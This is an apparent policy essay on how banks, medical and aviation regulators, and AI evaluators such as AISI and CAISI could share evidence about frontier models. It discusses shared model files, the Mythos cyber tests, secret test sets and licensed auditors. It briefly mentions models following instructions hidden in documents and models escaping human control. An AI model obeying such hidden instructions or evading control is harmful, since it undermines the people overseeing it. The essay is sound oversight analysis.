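A hundred banks that build lending assistants on one frontier model need to know many of the same things about it, such as where its training data came from, how often it misreads tables, and how much warning they will get before an update. Most of the answers are the same for every bank. The triage firm and the aircraft repair shop have similar questions, and so do the regulators of all three sectors. If one organization answered these questions well, the companies could spend more time testing their own products.

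### Repeated work and its cost

Deployers duplicate work when each questions the developer and tests the model separately, and authorities can do the same. AISI has evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and CAISI has a testing agreement with Anthropic. In August 2026 the European Commission used its AI Act powers for the first time, demanding information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had also obtained access to that model after a delay.

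Some repetition is useful. If two institutes test a model's hacking ability by different methods and get different results, both learn something about their methods. They learn much less when both ask for the same description of the training data.

The law firm Hall Render thinks a shared file on a model could reduce duplicate submissions to the FDA, but doesn't estimate by how much. An example shows what the saving would depend on. Suppose 100 banks each spend 40 working days on an evaluation, 25 on the model itself and 15 on the assistant they have built with it. Now suppose one team spends 60 days preparing a shared file on the model, and each bank spends five days checking that the file is sound and fits its own use.

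| Task | Days if every bank works alone | Days with a shared file |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the file | 0 | 60 |
| Examining the model itself | 100 × 25 = 2,500 | 0 |
| Checking the file | 0 | 100 × 5 = 500 |
| Testing each bank's assistant | 100 × 15 = 1,500 | 100 × 15 = 1,500 |
| Total | 4,000 | 2,060 |

The total falls by almost half. Each bank saves 20 days, so three banks are enough to make up for the time spent on the file. The saving can never exceed half, however many banks join, because each still has 20 days of work to do. But a more thorough file would add little to the total. If the team spent 180 days on it, more than seven times what any one bank would have spent on the model, the total would rise only to 2,180 days.

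The example assumes that every bank would otherwise do the full 25 days. A credit union with a dozen employees would probably do none of them. With the shared file, it would spend five extra days but get evidence it couldn't have produced itself.

### Master files for medical devices

A company that makes a part for medical devices may not want its customers to know how the part is made. It can instead give the details to the FDA in a confidential device master file. In MedTech Dive, the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compares this to a gel capsule maker showing its recipe to the FDA but not to the drug company.

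The FDA's *Device Master Files*, a guide for suppliers, explains that the supplier writes a letter for each customer authorizing the FDA to consult its file, and the customer includes the letter in its own submission. The supplier can't withdraw the authorization after the FDA has consulted the file and approved the customer's device. The FDA suggests this arrangement for a material or process that several products share, such as a sterilization method. It also tells suppliers to warn their customers before changing anything, because a customer might otherwise sell a device that differs from the one the FDA approved.

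In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether foundation model developers could use the same program. According to Hall Render, a file might describe a model's architecture, training data sources, known limitations and ways of failing, results on health tests and for different patient groups, and the developer's commitments about updates. Filing would be voluntary, and a file would not authorize the model for any medical use. The triage firm would still have to show that its tool, with its own instructions, was safe and effective when used by nurses in an emergency department.

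The idea has some precedent. Innolitics reports that when it consulted the FDA in 2024 about a product built on a foundation model, the agency suggested a master file in its minutes.

Secrecy makes such a file less useful to the company that depends on it. Suppose a developer discloses in the file that its model often misreads drug doses in scanned notes. The FDA's reviewer would know this, but the triage firm might not, and might never test for it. The reviewer would have to request the right test without revealing the reason. Errors or gaps in the file could also hurt the firm's submission, even though the firm had never seen the file.

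A master file also has limited use across regulators. Even within the FDA, a supplier whose information is also relevant to a drug has to submit a separate file to the drug center, though the device center may already have the same information. The letters of authorization cover submissions to the FDA, so a bank examiner couldn't use them to read what a developer had filed about the same model.

Developers may not file at all. Innolitics quotes the FDA's concern about their "limited incentive to disclose" and suggests that developers could use the files to compete for device makers' business. That might persuade a developer that wants medical customers, but it would matter less to one that earns nearly all its money elsewhere.

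### Shared suppliers in banking

The three US bank regulators often examine large technology suppliers jointly, so a supplier with customers under all three agencies can go through one examination. The agencies rate the supplier and share part of their report with its client banks. They still expect each bank to do its own checks, since a joint examination can't cover how every bank has set up the service.

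Suppliers also commission their own audits. Many cloud companies pay an accounting firm to examine their security, then give the resulting SOC 2 report to all their customers. These reports often list controls that the customers have to operate, such as closing the accounts of employees who leave. A bank that reads only the auditor's favorable opinion may miss the controls it is responsible for.

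In Britain, the Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once as critical third parties. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then oversee them jointly. According to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, the rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no one until the Treasury made its first designations in July 2026. The first four were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The next five were BlackRock, Bloomberg, the payment companies Bottomline and Form3, and the financial technology firm Broadridge (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

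The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The EU's three financial authorities designated 19 suppliers in November 2025. To choose them, the authorities started with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the 19 as providers of cloud services, data centers, networks and technology made for finance.

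Neither list includes a company that mainly develops AI models. Google and Microsoft do develop them, but the UK regulators oversee only specific services of theirs that the financial system depends on. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. As of early December the government had designated only cloud providers.

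The EU may be the first to add a specialist developer. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a Paris conference on December 2 said such companies were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who helps direct oversight under DORA, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. The officials gave no timetable.

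If the EU designated Anthropic or OpenAI, one lead overseer could demand information, inspect the company and issue recommendations, and hundreds of banks might have fewer questions to ask. But the questions it settled would mostly concern whether the service stays available and secure, and a model that is always available can still misread self-employed applicants' incomes. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that the British regime covers only the resilience of suppliers' services, and that banks remain responsible for their own arrangements.

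Two regimes can also duplicate each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are now subject to both, and Bloomberg's European director told Wraight's newspaper that "a coherent global approach will be key". UK and EU regulators signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing such suppliers (*UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Joint oversight has its own costs, and the UK regulators are consulting until January 19, 2027 on how to recover them (*Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, Financial News, 2026).

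### Reusable software in aviation

Several aircraft manufacturers may buy the same operating system for their onboard computers. In 2004 the FAA published an advisory circular, AC 20-148, on how to reuse the evidence for such a component. The FAA first reviews the component as part of an aircraft or equipment project. It can then issue a letter of acceptance, which lets later manufacturers rely on much of the same evidence without a full new review.

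The component's developer states which objectives in the software standard its evidence meets fully, which it meets partly, and which it leaves to the manufacturer. For example, the developer of an operating system can show that the code matches the design, but the manufacturer has to show that the system runs fast enough on its own hardware. The developer also provides a data sheet listing the component's limits, assumptions and known faults. The letter doesn't guarantee that the FAA will accept the component in the next aircraft.

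A frontier model couldn't get such a letter, because nobody can trace its behavior to written requirements. But the banks' shared file could use the same format. It could fully cover how often the model misreads a clean table, and partly cover whether the model follows instructions hidden in documents, since each bank adds its own filters. It couldn't cover whether loan officers notice the assistant's mistakes.

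### When one authority relies on another

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer's quality system can serve regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. An auditing organization that the regulators recognize visits the factory and checks it against the requirements of each country where the manufacturer sells. The FDA can use the report instead of its own routine inspection, and Canada requires a certificate from the program before it licenses most devices above the lowest risk class. The audit covers how a company designs and makes its devices, but each country still decides whether a particular device may go on sale.

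The aviation safety agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, goes further for some products. For many standard parts and simple design changes, each side accepts the other's approval without its own technical review. The second authority looks more closely at a new airliner, concentrating on matters such as unusual features. The agreement also covers maintenance, so a European repair shop can get FAA approval based largely on European inspections.

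Recognition depends on trust in the other authority's work, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes damaged that trust. EASA did its own review of the redesigned aircraft, including flight tests, and cleared it to fly again in January 2021, about two months after the FAA.

Both arrangements join authorities that regulate the same industry and ask similar questions, unlike a medical regulator and a bank supervisor. Authorities in different sectors can share evidence about a model much more easily than they can share approvals. The FDA and the OCC could both use a measurement of how often a model misreads tables, but neither could adopt the other's decision about whether that rate was acceptable, because a misread blood test and a misread bank statement have different consequences.

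### What makes an evaluation reusable

Evidence about a model applies to the version tested. A product name doesn't identify that version, because a developer can change the filters or built-in instructions and keep the name. If the banks' file covers a version from March and the developer replaces that version in June, the banks have 60 days' worth of evidence about a version none of them uses. The file should therefore identify the exact version and settings, and the developer should keep that version available long enough to make the evaluation worthwhile.

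A reusable evaluation also needs to state its assumptions. Engineers learned this in 1996, when the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket built up sideways speed faster, producing a number too large for part of the program to store. The backup computer ran the same software and had failed the same way. In the banks' case, the team might have tested the model on typed English documents, and a bank that feeds it photographs of Spanish payslips would need to know that.

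Developers have to give notice of changes early enough for people to act on it. Suppose six people can update the file in ten working days, and one person at each bank then needs five days to check it and 15 to retest the assistant. The banks would need 30 working days, or six weeks, with the old version still running. A developer that gave two weeks' notice would force them to choose between stopping the assistant and using a model they hadn't tested. For medical devices, Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering a range of controls on changes, from a note in the maker's quality records to the agency's permission beforehand.

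Finally, each deployer has to test its finished product. The file might show that the model misreads one clean table in 200. If a bank's scanner blurs small print, its assistant might misread one in 20, and the file wouldn't show this. The 15 days each bank spends on its own assistant are therefore the part of the work it can't safely skip, though a bank under pressure to launch might be tempted to rely on the file instead.

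### Spreading one evaluator's mistake

When many regulators rely on one evaluation, a mistake in it affects them all. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, sold breast implants that it had secretly filled with industrial silicone. A German notified body had certified the company's quality system, and under EU rules that certification allowed the company to sell the implants throughout the European market. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the company's implants.

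The banks can weigh this danger against the benefit of a deeper evaluation. Suppose each bank working alone for 25 days has a 50% chance of finding a serious fault in the model, while the team preparing the shared file has a 90% chance. With separate evaluations, about 50 of the 100 banks would miss the fault. With the shared file, the average would fall to ten, but there would be a 10% chance that all 100 miss it.

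This comparison overstates the case for the shared file in one respect. If 50 banks found the fault, at least one would probably tell the developer, who could fix it for everyone. A shared evaluation loses those extra chances to get the fault fixed unless the banks report what they find in their own tests and someone uses the reports to correct the file.

A second team could prepare its own evaluation, which would add 60 days for a total of 2,120. If the teams' mistakes were independent, both would miss the fault one time in 100. But people tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. The second team would add most if it used different methods, such as testing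 with real loan files if the first team had used invented ones.

On these figures, the case for sharing is still strong, because even with two teams the banks would do little more than half the work. But that case depends on using some of the saved effort to check the shared evaluation.

### Mistaking a review for approval

People may also read more into a review than the reviewer intended. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) warns that banks could treat the voluntary US review of frontier models as "a seal of inspection". That review tests cyber capabilities, so a bank that took participation as a sign of general quality could end up using a model that invents income figures.

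Regulators have faced this problem before. The FCA says that designating a supplier as critical "is not the same as authorisation". Under US device law, a maker commits misbranding if it suggests that a 510(k) clearance means its device is officially approved. The FDA's proposal that a master file should not authorize any use follows the same principle.

Disclaimers help, but a bank that could save 25 days of work has a reason to ignore them. Its examiner could counter this by crediting only evidence that identifies the model version, the tests and the assumptions. A bank could meet that standard with a good shared file but not with the White House review, because the benchmark is classified and the government has not disclosed what it tells anyone about the results.

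## How can expertise and access be shared?

A bank examiner can demand the loan files behind a lending assistant's recommendations but can't make the model developer hand over a version of the model without safeguards. AISI may get that version, but only if the developer agrees, and it has no right to see the bank's files. A full test of the assistant and the model inside it would need both the loan files and the version without safeguards.

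### What each side can see

Developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model that refuses to plan a cyberattack may still be able to plan one, and testers can measure that ability directly when the safeguards are reduced or removed. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models.

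However, researchers at AISI, a general evaluator, get no information about how developers train the leading models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If a model does well on a hacking test, they may not know whether it was trained on similar problems.

Domain regulators mostly see what the companies they oversee are required to show them, though they also hear about failures. For example, a US aircraft repair shop must report a serious defect to the FAA within 96 hours of finding it, but the report might not mention that a mechanic was using an AI assistant.

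| Evidence | General AI evaluator | Domain regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Model before release | Often, if the developer agrees | Rarely |
| Version with weaker safeguards | Often, if the developer agrees | Rarely |
| Developer's internal test results | Sometimes | Rarely, unless the developer files them voluntarily |
| Product design files and validation reports | Rarely | Yes, from companies it oversees |
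| Loan files, maintenance records and similar data | Only if the holder agrees | Often, from companies it oversees |
| Reports of injuries and defects | Not routinely | Yes |

Suppose three hospitals report in the same month that an AI triage tool rated a stroke as less urgent than it was. The FDA would have the reports but might not know that the developer had updated the model two weeks earlier. An evaluator who had tested both versions might know that the new one was worse at recognizing strokes, but not that anyone had been hurt. They could give each other the missing information by sharing the dates, the model versions and the type of error, without opening the rest of their files.

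### Mythos and the financial authorities

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The Bank of England and the FCA therefore had to learn about the model from AISI, Anthropic or other organizations with access.

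Six days after the announcement, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI found that Mythos completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once given access to the network. But the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, which is what a large bank's supervisor would most want to know.

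Financial authorities reacted within days. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, summoned the heads of several large banks. In Britain, leaders of the Bank of England, the Treasury, the FCA and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) were due to discuss Mythos the following week, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. They planned to meet at the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, where authorities and financial firms prepare together for disruptions.

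On May 13, AISI reported on a newer version of Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it succeeded on the same simulation in six of ten attempts. That increase alone is weak evidence of progress. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would succeed at least six times by chance about 18% of the time. Better evidence is that it also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

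#### The joint statement

Two days later, on May 15, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They judged that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. The body of the statement published by the FCA mentions neither Mythos nor AISI, so outsiders can't tell how far the authorities relied on AISI's tests or whether they had other evidence about banks with strong defenses.

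Their advice does fit AISI's findings. AISI had told organizations to attend to basics such as security updates and access controls, and the authorities warned that firms that had underinvested in such fundamentals would become more exposed. They asked firms to:

- make sure that boards understand the risks and take them into account when deciding what to spend;
- find and fix weaknesses faster and in larger numbers;
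- manage risks from suppliers and open-source software;
- limit what an attacker could reach, and consider automated defenses;
- be able to respond to disruption and recover quickly.

The second request could take a lot of work. Suppose a bank learns of 40 serious weaknesses a month and can fix 50. If AI tools raise the number it learns of to 200 a month, it will have 900 unfixed weaknesses after six months, even if it fixes 50 every month. It would have to automate some of the repairs, which the authorities warned carries its own risks.

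The authorities said they were reinforcing existing messages and did not intend to introduce new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie nevertheless advised companies to expect regulators to judge their controls against a more demanding threat. Baker McKenzie also found it unclear whether the advice to consider AI-enabled defenses applied to every firm or only to those using frontier AI.

Supervisors can check most of these things without access to Mythos. They can ask how long a bank takes to install an update, or have it practice restoring its payment system. But testing whether Mythos could break into a particular bank would require the model, which AISI had, as well as a realistic copy of the bank's network and people defending it. The bank had the network and the defenders.

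#### The briefing and what followed

Anthropic had information that AISI's simulations couldn't provide. According to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), it had disclosed that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws in existing software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Banks run much of this software. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic to brief the members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chairs and which coordinates financial rules among the G20 countries.

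On May 18 Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic was set to brief the Financial Stability Board (FSB). No public record appears to confirm that the briefing took place. Even if it did, the FSB would have relied on the company that built the model to choose what to disclose.

In July the Bank of England set up a forum for the most important UK-based banks and market operators to share their experience of using frontier AI for cyber defense. The FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC take part, but the Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) doesn't mention AISI. The NCSC works with AISI and could pass on its findings, though participants would learn more if they could question AISI's testers directly.

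The Bank also plans to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms would withstand disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It can run the test without the model, but it needs a realistic estimate of what an attacker could do. If it assumes an attack would take two weeks when a model could finish one in a day, banks could pass the test and still be unprepared.

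### When the domain body leads

In nuclear security, the domain agency knows far more than the developer about what would be dangerous. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to stop them from spreading. It doesn't regulate civilian nuclear plants and can't keep a model off the market. Its authority in this work comes from its knowledge, much of which is classified, so most of a developer's staff can't lawfully learn enough to tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous.

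Anthropic and the NNSA began working together in 2024. Anthropic supplied models, and NNSA specialists tested them in a classified setting and gave the company general feedback. The two then developed a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. Anthropic built it using a list of warning signs that the NNSA could share. They tested it on invented conversations, so the test didn't require Anthropic to hand over its users' chats or the NNSA to reveal its secrets.

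In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had sorted 96% of conversations correctly in early tests. Because dangerous conversations are rare, most of the classifier's alarms could still be false. If ten in a million conversations were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless ones, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every dangerous conversation. Someone at Anthropic would have to separate the real alarms from the false ones without knowing everything the NNSA knows.

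A similar division of labor would be easier to arrange for errors in use, because little of the knowledge needed is classified. Bank examiners could list the omissions that make a loan summary misleading, and AISI could turn the list into an automated test. The examiners would still have to check a sample of the results, as the NNSA did, because AISI's staff might not recognize an unusual debt.

### The US interagency task force

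The United States also has a standing group for joint tests, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. CAISI's predecessor set it up in November 2024 with the Departments of Defense, Energy (including ten of its national laboratories) and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Members study nuclear, biological, cyber and other risks by developing tests together and attacking models to find weaknesses, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

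NIST described the TRAINS group as active in May 2026, with participants from more than ten agencies. It didn't name the newer agencies in that description, and the original list didn't include the FDA, the FAA or any bank regulator. TRAINS is a good model for combining expertise on outside threats, but there is no sign that it tests for errors in triage or lending.

A task force doesn't guarantee that its members get the models they need. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, was one of the original members and is responsible for helping to defend critical infrastructure. According to the think tank IFP, CISA still lacked access to Mythos weeks after the model's release.

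The executive order of June 2026 gave the Treasury a larger role. The department is one of three that had to develop the classified cyber benchmark and the voluntary review of new models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Officials may build on CAISI's evaluations, and developers may work with the government to choose trusted partners for early access, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm. A bank could be one of those partners, but A&O Shearman notes that the order has no criteria for choosing them.

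### Staff, budgets and skills

The general evaluators are tiny compared with the regulators they might help.

| Body | Staff | Money | Relevant AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | About 100 (May 2026) | £360 million in government funding, over several years | Tests frontier models and their safeguards |
| CAISI | Enough money for about 28 technical staff, at most (estimate) | $10 million a year (November 2026) | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
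| FDA | Nearly 20,000 in 2024, before cuts of about 3,500 announced in March 2025 | About $7 billion (fiscal 2024) | Reviews evidence on medical devices that use AI |
| FCA | About 5,000 (2025) | About £780 million (2025–26) | Works with firms that are testing AI products |

The CAISI staff estimate is the center's $10 million divided by $350,000, IFP's figure for one technical employee, including overhead, and it leaves nothing for computing. IFP put the center's fiscal 2026 funding higher, at about $15 million, because it included part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, and $26 million for a minimal version. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 was $27 million.

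The regulators' staff totals are a poor measure of their ability to test a language model. Most FDA employees work on food, drugs and other matters unrelated to software, and most FCA staff supervise firms or enforce rules. Neither total shows how many people could design a test that a model won't recognize as one.

Hiring more of those people is difficult. AISI salaries below senior leadership reach £145,000 a year, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times. A medical or banking regulator would recruit from the same small group. CAISI has had trouble filling even its top job. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months, ABC News reported.

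### Ways to share

#### Secondments and joint teams

Lending staff is the quickest way to move expertise between agencies. If AISI lent two people to each of three regulators for six months, it would give up three person-years of work, or about 3% of its annual capacity. The same loan would take more than a tenth of CAISI's technical staff. IFP suggests that other agencies lend people to CAISI or buy evaluations from it, but considers these piecemeal measures too small to support even the minimal version of the center.

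Secondments should also go from regulators to evaluators. A nurse who now reviews medical devices for a regulator could spend three months at AISI explaining which triage mistakes matter, then return knowing how to question a developer's test results. What the nurse learned about testing would go out of date quickly, so one secondment wouldn't be enough.

Joint test teams suit work that needs AI expertise and sector expertise at the same time. British financial regulators already have a scheme called CBEST, in which approved specialists imitate real attackers and try to break into a bank's live systems under controlled conditions. AISI could help such a team work out what a frontier model would add to an attack. The team might run the model against a copy of the bank's network while the bank's staff defend the copy. This would fill the main gap in the Mythos tests without putting customers'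 payments at risk.

#### Secret test sets

If several regulators share a set of test cases and keep it secret, developers can't train their models on the answers. But when a tester sends questions to a model running on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to read them. The tester needs either an agreement that the developer won't keep the questions or a copy of the model on separate computers.

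Scores can also leak information. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each of which would answer 90% of all possible questions correctly. On a 400-question test, chance would typically shift each score by about 1.5 percentage points (the standard error). If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score nearly 93% on average. The developer could release that version and advertise its score, even though it is no better than the others and nobody there has seen a question.

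The evaluator could limit the number of attempts or save some questions for a final test. It could also withhold exact scores, but a triage firm that is told only that its model failed won't know whether to improve its handling of strokes or of infants. A small set of public examples similar to the secret questions would give the firm something to practice on.

#### Exchanging confidential results

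Regulators and evaluators can also share their findings without sharing the model or the test. US federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization, and UK law restricts what financial regulators may disclose about firms, so an agreement to share findings has to specify who may read them and how they may be used.

In many cases a short summary would be enough. AISI could tell the FCA which version it tested, under what conditions, and whether the model succeeded against active defenders, while keeping the attack methods to itself. The FCA could tell AISI that five banks had reported the same kind of break-in without naming the banks. Each would still have to trust the other's summary, so a few people on each side should be able to inspect the other's full records.

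### Secrets, security and goodwill

Developers worry that confidential material will reach their competitors, and the risk grows with the number of recipients. If each of ten agencies had a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, and the leaks were independent, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. This is a good reason to keep training details and internal results within a small group, but a much weaker reason to withhold a model's error rate on loan summaries, which a competitor could measure for itself.

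A version without safeguards would also be dangerous if malicious users obtained it. In May, about 40 organizations, mostly in the United States, had access to Mythos after the White House asked Anthropic not to distribute it more widely, according to CMS. But tight limits can leave defenders unprotected. In July, only a few banks in Britain had access, mainly local branches of American banks, and the large domestic banks had no date for getting it, according to CFi.CN (2026), a Chinese financial news site. AISI could have run tests to answer some of the bank supervisors' questions, but the banks would still have needed Mythos or a similar model to search their own systems for flaws.

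AISI's dependence on developers' goodwill is harder to fix, and it gives AISI a reason to avoid upsetting them. AISI's parent department also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. While AISI was testing Mythos, officials were hoping to persuade Anthropic to expand in the UK, City AM reported.

AISI does not seem to have lost access so far because of critical findings. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, yet a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had received the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable before their release. The 17-day interruption in autumn 2026 followed a White House request rather than a critical finding. A British bank supervisor who relied on AISI for early warnings would also have had to wait during that time.

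## How should responsibility be divided?

AISI can find that a model is dangerous but can't stop its release. The FDA can keep a triage tool off the market but seldom tests the model inside it. Proposals for bringing this knowledge and power together take four main forms:

- Domain regulators lead. Each decides what evidence it needs about AI in its own sector and obtains that evidence itself.
- One AI regulator leads. It tests models and has legal power over them, and in some versions over products too.
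- A central evaluator supports the domain regulators. It does the technical testing, and they make the decisions.
- Licensed private evaluators do the testing, and a public body oversees them.

### Domain regulators in the lead

An AI model that misreads a table can cause a wrong drug dose in a hospital or a wrong income figure in a bank. Domain regulators know how serious each mistake is, and they already have the legal powers, product files and injury reports they need to act.

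The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president, favored sector rules backed by shared central capacity in its 2024 *AI Accountability Policy Report*. It suggested that the federal government keep registries of high-risk AI uses, harmful incidents and audits. The government could also oversee evaluation and certification where needed. NTIA wanted some models and systems to be independently evaluated before and after release.

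If a registry also recorded which model version each product uses, regulators across sectors could see when product failures had followed the same model update.

Shared capacity would also require fewer staff. If 12 regulators each needed six people who could test a model, they would have to find 72 specialists, nearly three-quarters as many people as AISI employs.

But sector regulators' powers are poorly suited to threats from outside the sector. A bank supervisor can make banks strengthen their defenses, but it can't make a developer fix a model that criminals are using against those banks. A central office could do so only if it had its own power over developers, which would make it much more than a support service.

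### A single AI regulator

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called in July 2026 for a dedicated UK regulator of AI developers. According to MLex, the institute wants this regulator to be able to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when it identifies harm.

Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that powers over products might not be enough. His examples are models that start sexual conversations with children, help someone hack a bank, or escape human control. All of these harms can arise without a hospital or bank building anything.

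Some AI executives also support a new body. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that an agency should license the most capable models. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that the head of Google DeepMind called for a dedicated oversight body and that the White House may consider an independent regulator. Large developers could afford a licence more easily than their smaller competitors, which is a reason to examine the details of the executives' proposals.

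Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with Altman at the same hearing. She thought the government should build on its existing regulators. The British government took a similar position in its 2023 white paper on AI, warning that a new regulator covering every sector would "introduce complexity and confusion".

The aircraft maintenance assistant shows how that could happen. In the safer design, a language model finds the right procedure and a conventional program copies the values from the manual. If a mechanic got a wrong value, an AI regulator and an aviation authority might have to work out whether the model or the program had failed before they knew which of them should handle the case. The AI regulator would also have to hire people who understand aircraft maintenance, and others who understand triage and lending.

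Supporters can answer that the new regulator should oversee only models. This avoids most of the duplication, but the regulators could still disagree. Suppose an update fixes a weakness that hackers have been exploiting. The AI regulator wants every customer to install it today, while the device regulator wants hospitals to keep the old version until the triage firm has retested its tool. The law would have to specify whose decision prevails, and for how long.

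### A central evaluator behind the regulators

The Ada Lovelace Institute had put more emphasis on joint work with existing regulators two years earlier, in *Safety first?* (2024). The paper recommends that the UK's AISI and sector regulators develop ways to test products in context, because tests of a model alone can't show whether products built on it are safe. They could start with AI tools the government was already piloting, and study how those tools affected the staff who used them.

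Under this arrangement, one group of specialists serves every regulator, and each decision stays with the body that understands its consequences. The evaluator could also check that a developer had not submitted one version for evaluation and sold another. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns of this "bait-and-switch" because small changes to a product can override a model's safety features.

The drawback is that the evaluator may discover a danger that none of its partners has the power to stop, such as a model's ability to break into hospitals and banks.

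In 2024, the institute called for a change in the law to give AISI and the regulators access to models and their training data, and the power to block models or products that appeared too unsafe. It noted that established systems of safety regulation typically cost more than £100 million a year and suggested that industry might have to pay fees.

The institute went too far when it also held that testing is meaningful only if a regulator can refuse approval before release. The US road safety regulator doesn't approve cars before sale. Makers certify their own cars, and the regulator tests some of them and can order recalls. But the case for a power to stop release is much stronger for models whose weights the public can download, because nobody can recall those models afterwards.

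An evaluator with all these powers would differ little from an AI regulator for models, so the institute's 2026 proposal is less of a reversal than it seems.

### Licensed private evaluators

Private firms can expand faster than a government agency and pay more for scarce specialists, which is a large advantage if thousands of products need testing. The EU's notified bodies and the accountants who audit cloud companies are existing examples of private evaluators. The Ada Lovelace Institute has also supported certification schemes for outside evaluators, according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*, so an organization can support more than one of the four arrangements.

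The main worry is that a company will choose a lenient evaluator. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

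The result supports private testing under strict conditions, and suggests that these should cover who chooses and pays the evaluator. But repeating a test of whether a model could help build a weapon takes much longer than remeasuring smoke from a chimney, which a second team can do in an afternoon. The two teams testing the model might also reasonably disagree about the answer.

### What public bodies should test themselves

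A government could also keep some tests and leave others to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to see which tests governments keep. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors. The online platform regime is European and the others are American.

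The researchers divide an audit into three tasks: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

From these cases Stein and colleagues derive a three-step logic:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the risks are uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, the company's claims are expensive to verify, or the auditor needs sensitive information. Critical audits call for a public body or an auditor that one appoints.
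2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit efficiently, or could build them. If there are many audits and they don't require sensitive information, private firms may do them better.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

The researchers conclude that public bodies should take part directly in testing frontier models for critical risks when the tests require grey-box or white-box access. A testing team might combine officials, appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. Under public oversight, private evaluators could audit a developer's management and security and run standard black-box tests.

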